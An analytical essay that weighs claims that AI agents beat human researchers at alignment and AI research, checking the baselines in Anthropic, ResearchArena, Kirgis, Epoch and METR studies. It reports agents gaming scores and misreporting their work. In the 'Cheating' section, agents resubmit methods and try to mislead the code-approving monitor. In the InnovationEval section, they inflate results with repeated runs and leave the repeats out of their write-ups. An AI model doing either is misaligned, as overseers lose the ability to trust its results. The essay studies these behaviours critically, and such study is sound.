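In *Import AI 454*, Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic and so not an outsider, sees the experiment as a very early sign that AI research itself could be automated. He considers proposing the research directions the only meaningful role people played. But people also chose the problem and its measure, built the data sets, wrote the starting code and caught the cheating. The directions may have been the most dispensable human contribution, since agents without them still did far better than the authors.

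Critics mostly accept the result but question how much of alignment research resembles this task. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, point out that optimizing a score doesn't enable agents to choose hypotheses or decide what evidence would settle a question. In their tests on open-ended questions, agents did the engineering but failed at the research. They mention the weak-to-strong study among cases of agents beating expert performance, but in a table they describe it more cautiously, and more accurately, as an improvement over a "bounded human comparison".

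Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), make an objection that would apply even if the human baseline were perfect. Developers can't safely test whether a very capable AI is aligned by deploying it, so they have to use substitutes that are easier to measure and judge how much those reveal about alignment. Bowkis and colleagues argue that human judgement on such matters is systematically flawed, and that agents trained to satisfy human reviewers will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers miss. They cite the weak-to-strong experiment as an example of an early stage of automation, in which people still make most of these judgements.

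PGR is also a substitute of this kind. Burns and colleagues warned in 2023 that their experiment might be easier than the real problem, because the student's training data already includes much human writing about the tasks it is learning. A superhuman model's most important knowledge might have no counterpart in its training data, which could make it harder to elicit. Several of the agents' methods rely on the student's existing knowledge, so they could be especially vulnerable to this difference. Even if the 0.97 result had no flaws, it would not show whether the method could help people supervise a model more capable than themselves.

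Anthropic replies that progress on measurable problems could help with problems that are hard to measure. If agents found a weak-to-strong method that worked across many fields, developers could use it to train agents for tasks that are hard to score. In a related essay, *Alignment is not solved*, Leike argues that much of alignment research is already measurable, with PGR covering several areas. But Leike also reports little progress on hard tasks without clear criteria, despite a good deal of work in 2025. The April experiment doesn't change that, because the best method lost half its score between maths and code, which are both easy to grade.

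The conclusion about practicality *stands in a narrower form*. For about $18,000, agents can search for better methods on a problem where results can be scored quickly and automatically, if people design the scoring, watch for cheating and test the winning methods on new data. The experiment covers only one such problem, and the agents' methods have not yet improved a production model.

The main claim, that the agents outperformed human researchers, also holds in a narrower form. On one chat task with two small models, the best method from nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents recovered 97% of the performance gap. The agents had 800 agent-hours, starting directions and code from the authors, and unlimited access to the scoring server. Two of the authors had recovered 23% in seven days by tuning four published methods. Their exact hours, computing budget and any help they had from AI are unpublished.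 This baseline doesn't support the stronger claim that agents are better than researchers at inventing weak-to-strong methods, because the two authors weren't trying to invent any.

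## Written proposals from 28 safety researchers as the baseline

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI agents had outscored 28 AI safety researchers at designing training methods that make small language models behave better. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, and the researchers closed 20%. The 85% is the average for the winning methods from several runs, and in the run Anthropic shows, the agents tried more than 150 methods. The 20% is the average for six written proposals by researchers who never saw a test result, and the best of the six closed 68%. The agents' methods also worked on larger models and on benchmarks the agents had not seen. This is good evidence that the methods work, but it doesn't show that the agents have better ideas than the researchers.

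### The task and the score

Anthropic used two of its own researchers as the human baseline for its weak-to-strong experiment in April. It paid outsiders to provide the baseline for *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). That study covers ten alignment failures, which are ways a model can behave against its developers' intentions. One is sycophancy, in which a model gives up a correct answer because the user disagrees.

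For each failure, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, after four other agents had surveyed the literature. Each agent proposed a method, wrote it up as a short paper and waited for a monitoring model to approve the code. It then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one Nvidia H200 chip, received the scores and tried again. The agents shared their results and code. The rules barred them from training the model on benchmark data or a stronger model's answers.

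For each failure, the agents try to improve the model's scores on three to five benchmarks. The study reports each score as the share of the gap closed, where 0 is the model's result before training and 1 is a perfect result.

The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares. With three benchmarks, that means multiplying the shares and taking the cube root. Here is an invented example:

| Benchmark | Before | After | Share of gap closed |
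|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.90 | 80% |
| B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 50% |
| C | 0.20 | 0.40 | 25% |

The overall score is the cube root of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25, or 46%. If benchmark C rose only to 0.21, the overall score would fall to 17%. If C stayed at 0.20, the overall score would be zero, however well the method did on A and B. The study's benchmarks average around 200 test examples, so a difference of 0.01 is about two answers. An agent that gets a zero can see which benchmark caused it and fix the method, but a researcher who has already handed in a proposal can't.

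A method also scores zero if its 95% confidence interval on any of three ability tests (general knowledge, maths and following instructions) lies entirely below the original model's. This rule is lenient, since Chen and colleagues calculate that a model can lose roughly 11 to 13 points and still pass. All ten of the agents' reported methods made the model worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Any one of those drops could be noise, but drops in all ten suggest that the methods do weaken this ability.

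Anthropic says in its announcement that the agents found fixes for all ten failures "without degrading capabilities". This check supports only the narrower claim that none of the methods caused a drop large enough for it to detect.

### The researchers and their proposals

According to the appendix on recruitment, Surge AI, a company that supplies expert-written data, recruited the 28 researchers from a pool it had already vetted. Each had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They chose the failure they were most confident about fixing. Together they wrote 30 proposals covering seven of the ten failures.

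Each researcher had up to eight hours per proposal, paid at $150 an hour, and filled in a web form describing the training objective, the data sources and how to generate the data. They had the full rules, the list of benchmarks and worked examples. They could use AI assistants to find papers and write up the proposal, but the idea had to be their own. A second expert reviewed each proposal and could approve, correct or reject it. Surge AI gave the slots of rejected proposals to new participants, which probably raised the human average a little.

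The 28 researchers were well qualified and the pay was good, although Chen and colleagues describe no bonus for a high score. They point out that researchers at leading AI companies might have stronger incentives and more time and resources. The bigger limitation is that the 28 researchers ran no experiments, so they could not revise an idea after seeing how it did. The study team turned each proposal into code, trained the model with three random seeds and recorded the score.

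The baseline records only a first attempt, but the researcher who wrote the best proposal on deception was planning a series of experiments. This researcher called the suggested settings "starting values to tune", expected the choice among saved versions of the model to matter more than any of those settings, and included a fallback in case the model lost too much ability. The score also depends on how well the study team filled in the details, and that team had built the competing agents.

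### Three ways to report the deception result

Anthropic gives two comparisons for deception. The agents closed 85% of the gap, against a human average of 20%, and their best method "performed 20% better than the best human proposal". The comparisons differ because the first uses the average of the six human proposals and the second uses the best one.

A chart in the paper labels the two highest human scores on deception, 68% and 51%. The six human proposals averaged 20%, and those two scores alone would give an average of (68 + 51) ÷ 6, or 19.8%, so the other four evidently scored about zero. The best method in the agents' main run closed 82%, which is 14 percentage points more than the best human proposal. "20% better" is the relative difference, since 82 ÷ 68 is 1.21.

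| Agents' figure | Researchers' figure | Lead in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85%, average of the best methods from several runs | 20%, average of six proposals | 65 | 4.3 |
| 85%, average of the best methods from several runs | 68%, best of six proposals | 17 | 1.25 |
| 82%, best method in the main run | 68%, best of six proposals | 14 | 1.2 |

The first row compares the agents' winning methods with all of the researchers' attempts, including the failures. To get a figure comparable to the 20%, Anthropic would have to average every method the agents tried, some of which also failed. When Chen and colleagues audited a method from near the bottom of the agents' deception leaderboard, the model behaved worse than it had before any training.

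### Results on all seven failures

The human scores below do not take the ability check into account. "Reward hacking" here means a fault that the agents were trying to fix in the small models.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Human proposals | Best human score | Agents' methods | Agents' best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | States a falsehood under pressure | 6 | 68% | 163 | 82% |
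| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 7 | 10% | 152 | 67% |
| Sycophancy | Drops a correct answer to agree with the user | 4 | 12% | 221 | 26% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document | 3 | 15% | 151 | 79% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 1 | 23% | 162 | 41% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 4 | 0% | 170 | 60% |
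| Reward hacking | Games a measure instead of doing what the user wants | 5 | 0% | 44 | 96% |

On the last three failures, no human proposal both passed the ability check and scored above zero, so any method that did both would have beaten the researchers. On power seeking, the human baseline is only one proposal, which failed the check.

The agents won on all seven failures, but they would probably have done so even if their ideas had been no better than the researchers'. If every method, human or AI, were an independent draw from the same distribution, the best of the agents' 163 deception methods would still beat the best of the six human proposals 96% of the time (163/169). Multiplying the equivalent figures for all seven failures gives a 77% chance that the agents would win on every one.

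Noise also favours whoever has more attempts, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that taking the best of roughly 150 scored methods biases the agents' figure upwards. As a rough estimate, suppose that a failure has three benchmarks with 200 questions each and that the model starts at 50%. A score of around 82% would then have a standard deviation of about 2 points from chance alone. By the best-of-k arithmetic, the best of 150 equally good methods would score about 6 points too high. That could be nearly half of the lead on deception, but only a small part of the 57-point lead on jailbreaks. The large leads more likely come from the agents' opportunity to learn from each result.

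The agents' strongest result was on reward hacking, where they beat all five human proposals almost as soon as they began, before they could have learned much from feedback. On the other six failures, they needed between 2.8 and 14.5 hours.

The average is 6.4 hours over all seven failures and 8.6 hours over the four with a valid human score. These are elapsed hours for a team of five agents, so 6.4 hours is 32 agent-hours. Chen and colleagues describe the time as typically within one working day, which sounds like parity with the researchers' eight hours because it counts only elapsed time.

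The agents' advantage on cost is much clearer. Each agent costs about $4 an hour in model fees, so five running the full 48 hours would cost $960. One eight-hour proposal costs $1,200, and the six on deception cost up to $7,200. Chip time is extra, but it would have to cost several times as much as the model fees to close that gap.

### How similar the best ideas were

On deception, the best human proposal and the agents' best method both train the model on its own honest answers, so that it answers a question asked under pressure as it would answer the plain question. The researcher concentrated the training on prompts where the model had given in to the pressure. The agents added pairs of examples that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one, which teaches the model to correct false statements without contradicting true ones.

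A researcher's idea reached 68% without any prior testing, and the agents needed 9.7 hours of experiments to beat that score with a variation on the same approach. The researcher could quite possibly have gained another 14 points with a few days of tuning.

The agents weren't especially original either. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same published technique. AI judges rated how surprising the best ideas were from 1 to 100. The human ideas scored 36 on sycophancy and 41 on power seeking, while the agents' winners scored 39 and 42. When Chen and colleagues let agents test only ideas that a judge rated as surprising, the winners' ratings rose to 64 and 66. The judges were Claude models, so they and the agents may treat the same ideas as obvious.

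### Transfer to new benchmarks and larger models

The evidence that the agents' methods work is stronger than the evidence that the agents beat the researchers. Each of the ten failures has one benchmark held out from the agents, and on all ten benchmarks, the failure's top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model. The gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

Another test used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents difficult situations for another and a judge rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on nearly every type of failure and conversation length. Nothing in the main study was selected using Petri scores, so best-of-k selection did not inflate this result.

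The methods transferred because the agents had to improve several benchmarks at once. When Chen and colleagues had a team optimise for a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. The same method closed only 2.0% of the gap on a second prompt-injection benchmark, and it made the model worse on a third, widening the gap by 11.9%.

The Petri results also cast doubt on how much the agents' lead on deception matters. The untrained model scored 7.5, where lower is better. A method from the middle of the agents' leaderboard lowered this to 5.4, and the winning method lowered it to 5.7. The agents' gains between the middle and the top of the leaderboard therefore made no measurable difference in the audit. The audit covered only a few methods, so it can't rule out a small benefit. But a 14-point lead over the best human proposal might not make a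 model any safer, and the paper reports human scores only on the benchmarks that the agents were optimising.

### Starting the agents from human ideas

Chen and colleagues also used the 30 proposals as starting points. In 30 new runs, the agents had to implement one human idea first and then improve on it, though they could abandon it after a fair try. Another 30 runs on the same failures and models started without a human idea. The two groups reached similar scores.

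On jailbreaks, the study also compared teams given no human idea, one shared idea, or a different idea for each of the five agents, with seven runs of each kind. The teams with no human idea finished slightly ahead, but the difference was within the noise. Giving each agent a different idea made the search more varied at first, but the agents settled on one approach within about 20 methods.

From this, Chen and colleagues suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. The experiment supports a narrower claim, that one written proposal at the start made no detectable difference on seven failures with ready-made benchmarks. At least ten of the 30 proposals had scored zero, so many of the runs began from an idea that didn't work. The agents in both groups could also read the published research that the human ideas drew on. Chen and colleagues say that the experiment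 doesn't test whether human ideas help. People also guided the agents by choosing the failures and benchmarks and writing the rules.

Chen and colleagues don't claim that the result carries over to research that is hard to grade. They regard their own task as comparatively safe to automate because benchmarks measure what works. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that human reviewers will catch agents' mistakes, and add that agents with the same weights and training data tend to make the same errors.

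### Cheating

A monitoring system read the transcripts of 1,601 attempts and flagged 39 of them (2.4%) for cheating. Some of these involved more than one kind of cheating. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. In ten, an agent wrote training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight, an agent tried to mislead the model that approved its code. Only one of the 39 attempts reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result.

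The true rate of cheating could be higher, because the monitor was itself a set of Claude models. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, since plans to cheat still tend to appear in Opus 4.8's reasoning. Undetected cheating is unlikely to explain the main results, because the agents had no access to the held-out data, and a method that only imitated the scored benchmarks would probably have failed on that data.

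Refusing more requests is an easier way for a model to look safe. In a week-long run on a 32-billion-parameter model, the agents tried to fix ten failures at once under a rule against refusing harmless requests. The best method that broke the rule scored 48.0, compared with 21.6 for the best method that obeyed it.

### Anthropic's own training as a baseline

The study's final comparison uses Anthropic's training for its commercial models as the baseline. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8, before it had received most of that training. Sonnet 5's best method closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 used about 2,400 training examples, which Anthropic describes as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure.

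The two kinds of training had different goals. Sonnet 5 chose its method by how well the method scored on a Petri audit, and the 65% comes from that audit. Anthropic's staff have to prepare a model for everything its users might ask, including many risks the audit doesn't cover. PostTrainBench's comparison with official chatbots has the same problem.

The claim that Sonnet 5 nearly matched the production model's alignment scores *stands in a narrower form*, because the result comes from one audit of ten failures, and the agent was optimising for that audit. The claim of 15,000-fold efficiency is *not supported by its baseline*, because the production procedure does a much larger job.

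### What a fair comparison would need

Chen and colleagues don't call their result a direct comparison with the researchers, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas. They present it as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods and people refine them. Anthropic's announcement repeats the caveat about the comparison directly after the deception figures. The revised paper has a more modest title, and its abstract describes the human methods as "one-shot".

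There are two ways to make the comparison fair. The easier one is to take the feedback away from the agents. Chen and colleagues already have the data to do this. They could take the first proposal from each of the 30 runs without human ideas, which the agent wrote before seeing any scores, and compare the average score of those proposals with the average score of the human ones.

The expensive way is to let the researchers test their ideas and get feedback. Several people would work on each failure, with the same chips, scoring system and literature survey as the agents, and enough time to run dozens of experiments. At $150 an hour, a 40-hour week would cost $6,000 per person, so three people on each of the seven failures would cost $126,000, excluding chip time. The evaluators should then retrain each side's chosen method with new seeds and score it on the held-out benchmark, which neither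 side optimised for.

Anthropic's headline claim is that Claude outscored 28 human safety researchers who had up to eight hours to devise methods. For each of seven alignment failures, five Opus 4.8 agents spent up to 48 hours testing and revising 44 to 221 methods, and the best of these scored higher than the best of one to seven written proposals from the researchers. The researchers had up to eight paid hours per proposal and could use AI to search and write, but they ran no experiments. The claim *stands in a narrower form*. The stronger claim that agents have better ideas than experienced safety researchers is *not supported by its baseline*, because the agents had many more attempts and could learn from each one.

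## Human papers and reviewers as the baseline for open-ended research

Researchers also have to choose hypotheses, design experiments and notice when an approach has failed, and no program can score that work reliably. Evaluators therefore compare agents with published methods or ask human reviewers to judge the agents' papers. A paper by an AI system passed peer review at a conference workshop in 2025, but the workshop accepted about 70% of submissions. In stricter tests in 2026, agents did all the engineering for two open research questions, and researchers who had studied the same questions rejected both papers. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the gain from a training method it had never seen. These negative results also have weak baselines, because they cover very few cases and compare days of agent work with much longer human projects. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models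 were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, which can be true even if agents still fail at open-ended research.

### The AI Scientist's workshop paper

The AI Scientist, from Sakana AI, proposes ideas, writes and runs the code, and drafts a full paper. The company submitted three papers generated by the second version to a workshop at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). One scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana AI withdrew it, as agreed with the organisers beforehand. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first workshop paper written entirely by an AI system to pass peer review.

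A workshop is a smaller meeting attached to a conference, and usually has lower standards for acceptance. This one accepted about 70% of submissions, while ICLR's main conference accepted about 32%. If each of the three papers had had a 70% chance of acceptance, there would have been a 97% chance of at least one being accepted, and about two would have been accepted on average. One acceptance is therefore slightly below average for the workshop, but three papers are too few to show that the system was worse than the typical entrant.

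Sakana AI's staff also chose the three papers from a larger batch that the system had generated. Human researchers choose what to submit too, but the system was supposed to automate that choice. The review was fair to both sides, since the reviewers knew that some submissions might come from an AI but not which ones.

Acceptance is a noisy measure even at a leading conference. Kirgis and colleagues point to two experiments at NeurIPS, another leading ML conference, in which separate committees reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Because generating papers is also cheap, a developer could submit dozens and announce only the acceptances, though Sakana AI did disclose its two rejections.

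The company Intology reported a harder achievement in 2025, when the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics accepted a paper by its system, Zochi. But people helped prepare the manuscript, reviewed it internally and helped answer the conference's reviewers.

The claim that The AI Scientist passed peer review *stands in a narrower form*. Staff selected three of its papers from a larger batch, and one met the standard of a workshop that accepted about 70% of submissions. A claim that the system does research as well as human scientists is *not supported by its baseline*.

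### Ideas before and after anyone tries them

A paper's quality depends on both its idea and its execution. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) tried to isolate the idea. They recruited 49 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI concerned with text, to write one proposal each on an assigned topic. They paid $300 per proposal and offered a $1,000 bonus for each of the best five. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics, and an AI model then rewrote all the proposals in a uniform style so that the prose wouldn't reveal the author.

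Expert reviewers scored the proposals without knowing who had written them. On a ten-point scale, the AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, a statistically significant difference. The AI ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility.

The AI and the researchers chose their ideas differently. The AI generated about 4,000 ideas per topic, of which only about 200 were distinct, and an AI ranking determined which ones were developed. Most of the researchers came up with their idea after receiving the assignment, spent a few hours on it, and rated it as fairly ordinary by their own standards. People keep their best ideas for their own papers, and a $300 payment is unlikely to persuade them to submit those instead. The study therefore compared the top-ranked ideas from a large AI-generated pool with something close to a researcher's average idea.

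The ranking step was legitimate because it used no information from the human reviewers. Generating 4,000 ideas also costs almost nothing, so a lab could work this way. The result fairly describes what the system can offer, but it is poor evidence of whether the model is more inventive than the people.

In the follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang had 43 researchers carry out randomly assigned ideas from both groups. Each spent over 100 hours and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed blind. Scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty. The AI ideas lost their lead, and the human ideas scored higher on several measures.

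Random assignment makes this a strong design, because skilled researchers were as likely to get an AI idea as a human one. The results also change how to read the first study, because a proposal can sound original when it ignores a practical obstacle or skips a comparison that would show the method adds nothing, and reviewers find that out only once somebody has run the experiment. But the study had only 43 projects, so the evidence that the AI ideas' scores fell further is stronger than the evidence that the human ideas ended up better.

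The finding that experts judged AI ideas more novel *stands in a narrower form*. It applies to selected AI proposals compared with ordinary human ones before anyone tested them. The broader claim that AI has better research ideas is *not supported by its baseline*. The follow-up found that ratings of AI ideas fell more than ratings of human ideas once the ideas were carried out. That finding *stands as stated* for ideas from a 2024 model.

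### ResearchArena's 117 papers

Zhang and colleagues tested what happens when reviewers can see more than the finished paper. In May 2026 they published ResearchArena, a set of brief instructions that guides a general-purpose agent through the whole research process. Three agents each made three attempts at each of 13 computer science topics, producing 117 papers at about $9 each.

An AI reviewing tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, then scored the agents' papers and 200 human papers from ICLR 2025, 100 accepted and 100 rejected, on ICLR's ten-point scale. The tool doesn't recommend accepting or rejecting a paper, so Zhang and colleagues read each review and labelled which decision it leaned towards. For the agents' papers, they also compared the numbers in the text with the code's output and looked up the references.

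| | Average score | Reviews that favoured acceptance | Papers whose numbers didn't match the output | Papers with invented references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human papers, accepted | 5.59 | 76% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Human papers, rejected | 5.34 | 52% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 5.45 | 41% | 31% | 36% |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 4.93 | 13% | 5% | 8% |
| Kimi Code with K2.5 | 4.24 | 5% | 77% | 72% |

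The average ICLR submission would score 5.42 if the human scores are weighted by the conference's 32% acceptance rate (0.32 × 5.59 + 0.68 × 5.34). Claude Code scored slightly higher, at 5.45, so a developer could have announced that its agent matched the average ICLR author.

That announcement would have relied on a measure that barely separates good papers from bad ones. Human reviewers had scored the accepted papers 1.52 points higher than the rejected ones, while the AI tool scored them only 0.25 points higher. Claude Code's average, from 39 papers, has a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.22, so it is compatible with the averages for both accepted and rejected papers. In the labelled reviews, however, the tool favoured acceptance for about 60% of ICLR submissions, compared with 41% of Claude Code's papers, by the same weighting.

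Scores fell when the reviewers could inspect the code and logs. Claude Code dropped by 0.85 points to about 4.6, and Codex by 0.42 to about 4.5. Codex mostly reported its work honestly but ran small experiments, often on one dataset with one model. Kimi Code described ambitious methods that its code did not implement. It also spent the least time, about four hours per paper compared with 13 for Claude Code.

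The study has no human baseline for the inspection with code, which covered only the agents' papers and used the same three agents as reviewers. Human papers also contain errors and experiments that are too small, and their scores might also fall if a reviewer could search the authors' files. The rate of invented results in human papers would surely be far below 31%, but the study doesn't measure it.

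Zhang and colleagues conclude that none of the 117 papers reached the standard of a leading venue. Two of the researchers examined each paper together, knowing that agents had written all of it, and no conference reviewer took part. Most human submissions to ICLR don't reach that standard either, but 32% are accepted. At that rate, about 37 of the agents' papers would have been accepted, so zero would still be a striking result if independent reviewers confirmed it.

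The conclusion *stands in a narrower form*. The researchers who ran the study judged that none of 117 papers that three agents wrote in 4 to 13 hours, at about $9 each, was good enough for a leading venue. The claim that their true quality is far below that of human papers is *not supported by its baseline*, because nobody examined the human papers in the same way. The models date from early 2026, and their performance on a $9 budget is weak evidence of what agents can do with $3,000.

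### Two unpublished research questions

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents that larger budget. In their study, published in the summer of 2026, the agents worked on the central question of a NeurIPS submission that was not yet public. The submission's authors then graded the agent's paper as if reviewing it for the conference. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. The original paper could not contaminate the agent's work because its findings were not online. The graders had also spent months on the same question.

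One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is receiving data unlike what it was built for. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model fees, a separate GPU allowance, and full internet access. It ran in OpenClaw, a general-purpose open-source scaffold.

| Criterion | Personas paper | Tables paper |
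|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

The agents surveyed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 collaborators who predicted in advance how the engineering would go had expected them to get stuck in a loop of errors. People stepped in to fix one bug in the scaffold, extend the deadline by a day and request a more readable draft. The graders thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas.

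The research went wrong after those first hypotheses. Kirgis and colleagues identify five problems:

- The agents misjudged what a publishable paper needs. They relied on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings.
- They responded to criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and did not redesign the experiments.
- They didn't start again when an approach failed. On the tables question, the agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and then spent the remaining days on a paper arguing that no such method worked.
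- They managed their resources badly. Both spent less than half of their model budget, and the personas agent settled on a direction after five hours although it had set aside 42 for exploration.
- They lost track of instructions. Both papers ran past the nine-page limit, for which NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

The research agents could send drafts to a separate reviewing agent, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer did recommend accepting some early drafts, and both research agents gave that verdict too much weight. The same tool had barely distinguished accepted from rejected papers in ResearchArena.

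### What the two rejections can support

The graders were well qualified but far from neutral. They were judging a rival answer to their own question, they knew that an AI had written it, and they were coauthors of the study. Members of the core team disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. However, some of the criticisms, such as those about page counts or artificial datasets, can be checked without relying on the graders' opinions, and the AI reviewers had no competing paper to defend.

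The study's bigger gap is that it has no human score. Nobody graded the original papers on the same form or asked a researcher to answer either question in six days. The original papers took months and far more computing power. At $150 an hour, the agents' $3,000 would pay for 20 hours of a researcher's time, and very few people could take an open question to a NeurIPS paper in 20 hours. The rejections show that the agents fell short of a conference's standard, but not whether people with the same resources would have done better.

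More time might not have helped these agents, since they left so much of their budget unused. That is less clear for GPT-5.6 Sol, which Kirgis and colleagues ran on the tables question in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, to check whether OpenClaw had caused the other agents' weaknesses. Sol showed most of the same weaknesses, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, with almost 100 hours remaining. It had only a few hundred dollars left for writing the paper, so the budget did limit the result.

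OpenClaw probably did some harm to the agent's work. A conflict with Anthropic's models kept crashing the session, and the agent lost some of what it had learned at each restart. This happened 14 times on the tables question and five times on the personas question. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that it mattered much, because both papers failed in similar ways despite the different numbers of crashes. But a comparison of only two papers can't rule out a sizeable effect.

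The claim that agents can do the engineering of AI research but not the research itself *stands in a narrower form*. On two questions, Opus 4.8 completed the engineering with very little help, but the original authors, who were not blinded, rated its papers 2 and 1 out of 6. The claim that agents do worse than human researchers given the same six days and $3,000 is *not supported by its baseline*. Evaluators could test this by giving several PhD students the same time and money and having outside experts grade all the papers without knowing who wrote them.

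### Rediscovering a training method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval uses a numerical score instead of reviewers' judgments. In the test, which Owen and Bye (2026) describe in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, an agent has to invent a post-training method that improves on a strong existing one. The test compares the agent's result with that of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a human method from a recent paper. Roughly, SDPO gives a model its failed attempt together with feedback, then trains it to answer from the start as it would have with the feedback.

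The score is the share of SDPO's improvement over the existing method that the agent achieves, so the existing method scores 0% and SDPO scores 100%. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access, and neither had seen the SDPO paper in training.

On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over the existing method. But Sol's method also made training much slower, so it has to be compared with what the alternatives achieve in the same time. Suppose the existing method reaches 50 points in ten hours and SDPO reaches 60. If Sol's method reaches 53.5 points but needs 20 hours, it scores 35% when every method runs to the end. If it has only 51.5 points after ten hours, it scores 15% at equal training time. In the real test, Owen and Bye's adjustment gave Sol 15%, and they think even that gain came from methods Sol already knew. Owen (2026),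 in the full report of the same title, puts Fable 5 at 2%.

Both agents reported better results than these. They had repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the highest score, a gain from luck that disappears on retesting. Their working notes show that they knew this would inflate the score. Fable 5 barely mentioned the repeats in its write-up, and Sol left them out. Kirgis and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant reward hacking in their two main runs, where the agents tended to abandon attractive claims too readily. The findings may differ because InnovationEval gave the agents a number to raise and the NeurIPS questions did not.

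The newer models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 did better, but they had an unfair advantage because they had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without saying so in its write-up. Fable 5.1 tried SDPO, got several bad results and abandoned it. Even Fable 5 with the full text of the paper did not match the published result. Implementing a known idea was therefore a large part of the difficulty, as it had been on ResearchGym.

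Like the speedrun records, SDPO is a demanding baseline, and there is no estimate of how many hours it took. Epoch AI chose a method that had worked, and a typical human project might achieve less than 15% of SDPO's gain. If each of 20 research groups had a 5% chance of a gain that large, at least one would probably publish it, and an evaluator who picked that paper would be asking an agent to match the best of 20 groups. The SDPO researchers could also read the latest literature and talk to colleagues.

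Kirgis and colleagues left Fable 5 out of their study because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. If those limits also applied in Epoch AI's test, Fable 5's 2% result there understates what the underlying model can do. The limits evidently didn't block all such work, since Fable 5 had the best result in Prime Intellect's speedrun.

The claim that neither model found anything comparable to SDPO *stands in a narrower form*, limited to two models from mid-2026 and one successful human method. Owen and Bye's broader conclusion, that AI is far from automating AI research, is *not supported by its baseline*, because a single method can't represent the field. The test also no longer measures invention in models that already know the answer. Epoch AI plans to repeat it with other papers, which would help with both problems.

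### Why Anthropic's progress can speed up anyway

While these agents were failing at open-ended research, METR spent eleven weeks studying whether AI had sped up research inside Anthropic, using internal data and about 15 staff interviews. METR concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

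The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists METR's estimates:

| What METR estimated | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Growth of Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
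| The same, under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Growth with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Including unreleased models raises the estimate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that an earlier estimate in one of Anthropic's system cards was about 1.7 times.

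METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. By simple arithmetic, if progress is now twice as fast as before, the additional help from AI contributes 0.8 times the old rate, and Anthropic would still be moving at 1.2 times its old speed without it.

The baseline here is an earlier period at Anthropic, when staff were already using AI, and no person competes with an agent. The estimate therefore measures how much faster a company moves with better AI tools when people still choose what those tools work on. Kirgis and colleagues tested whether an agent could do the whole job alone.

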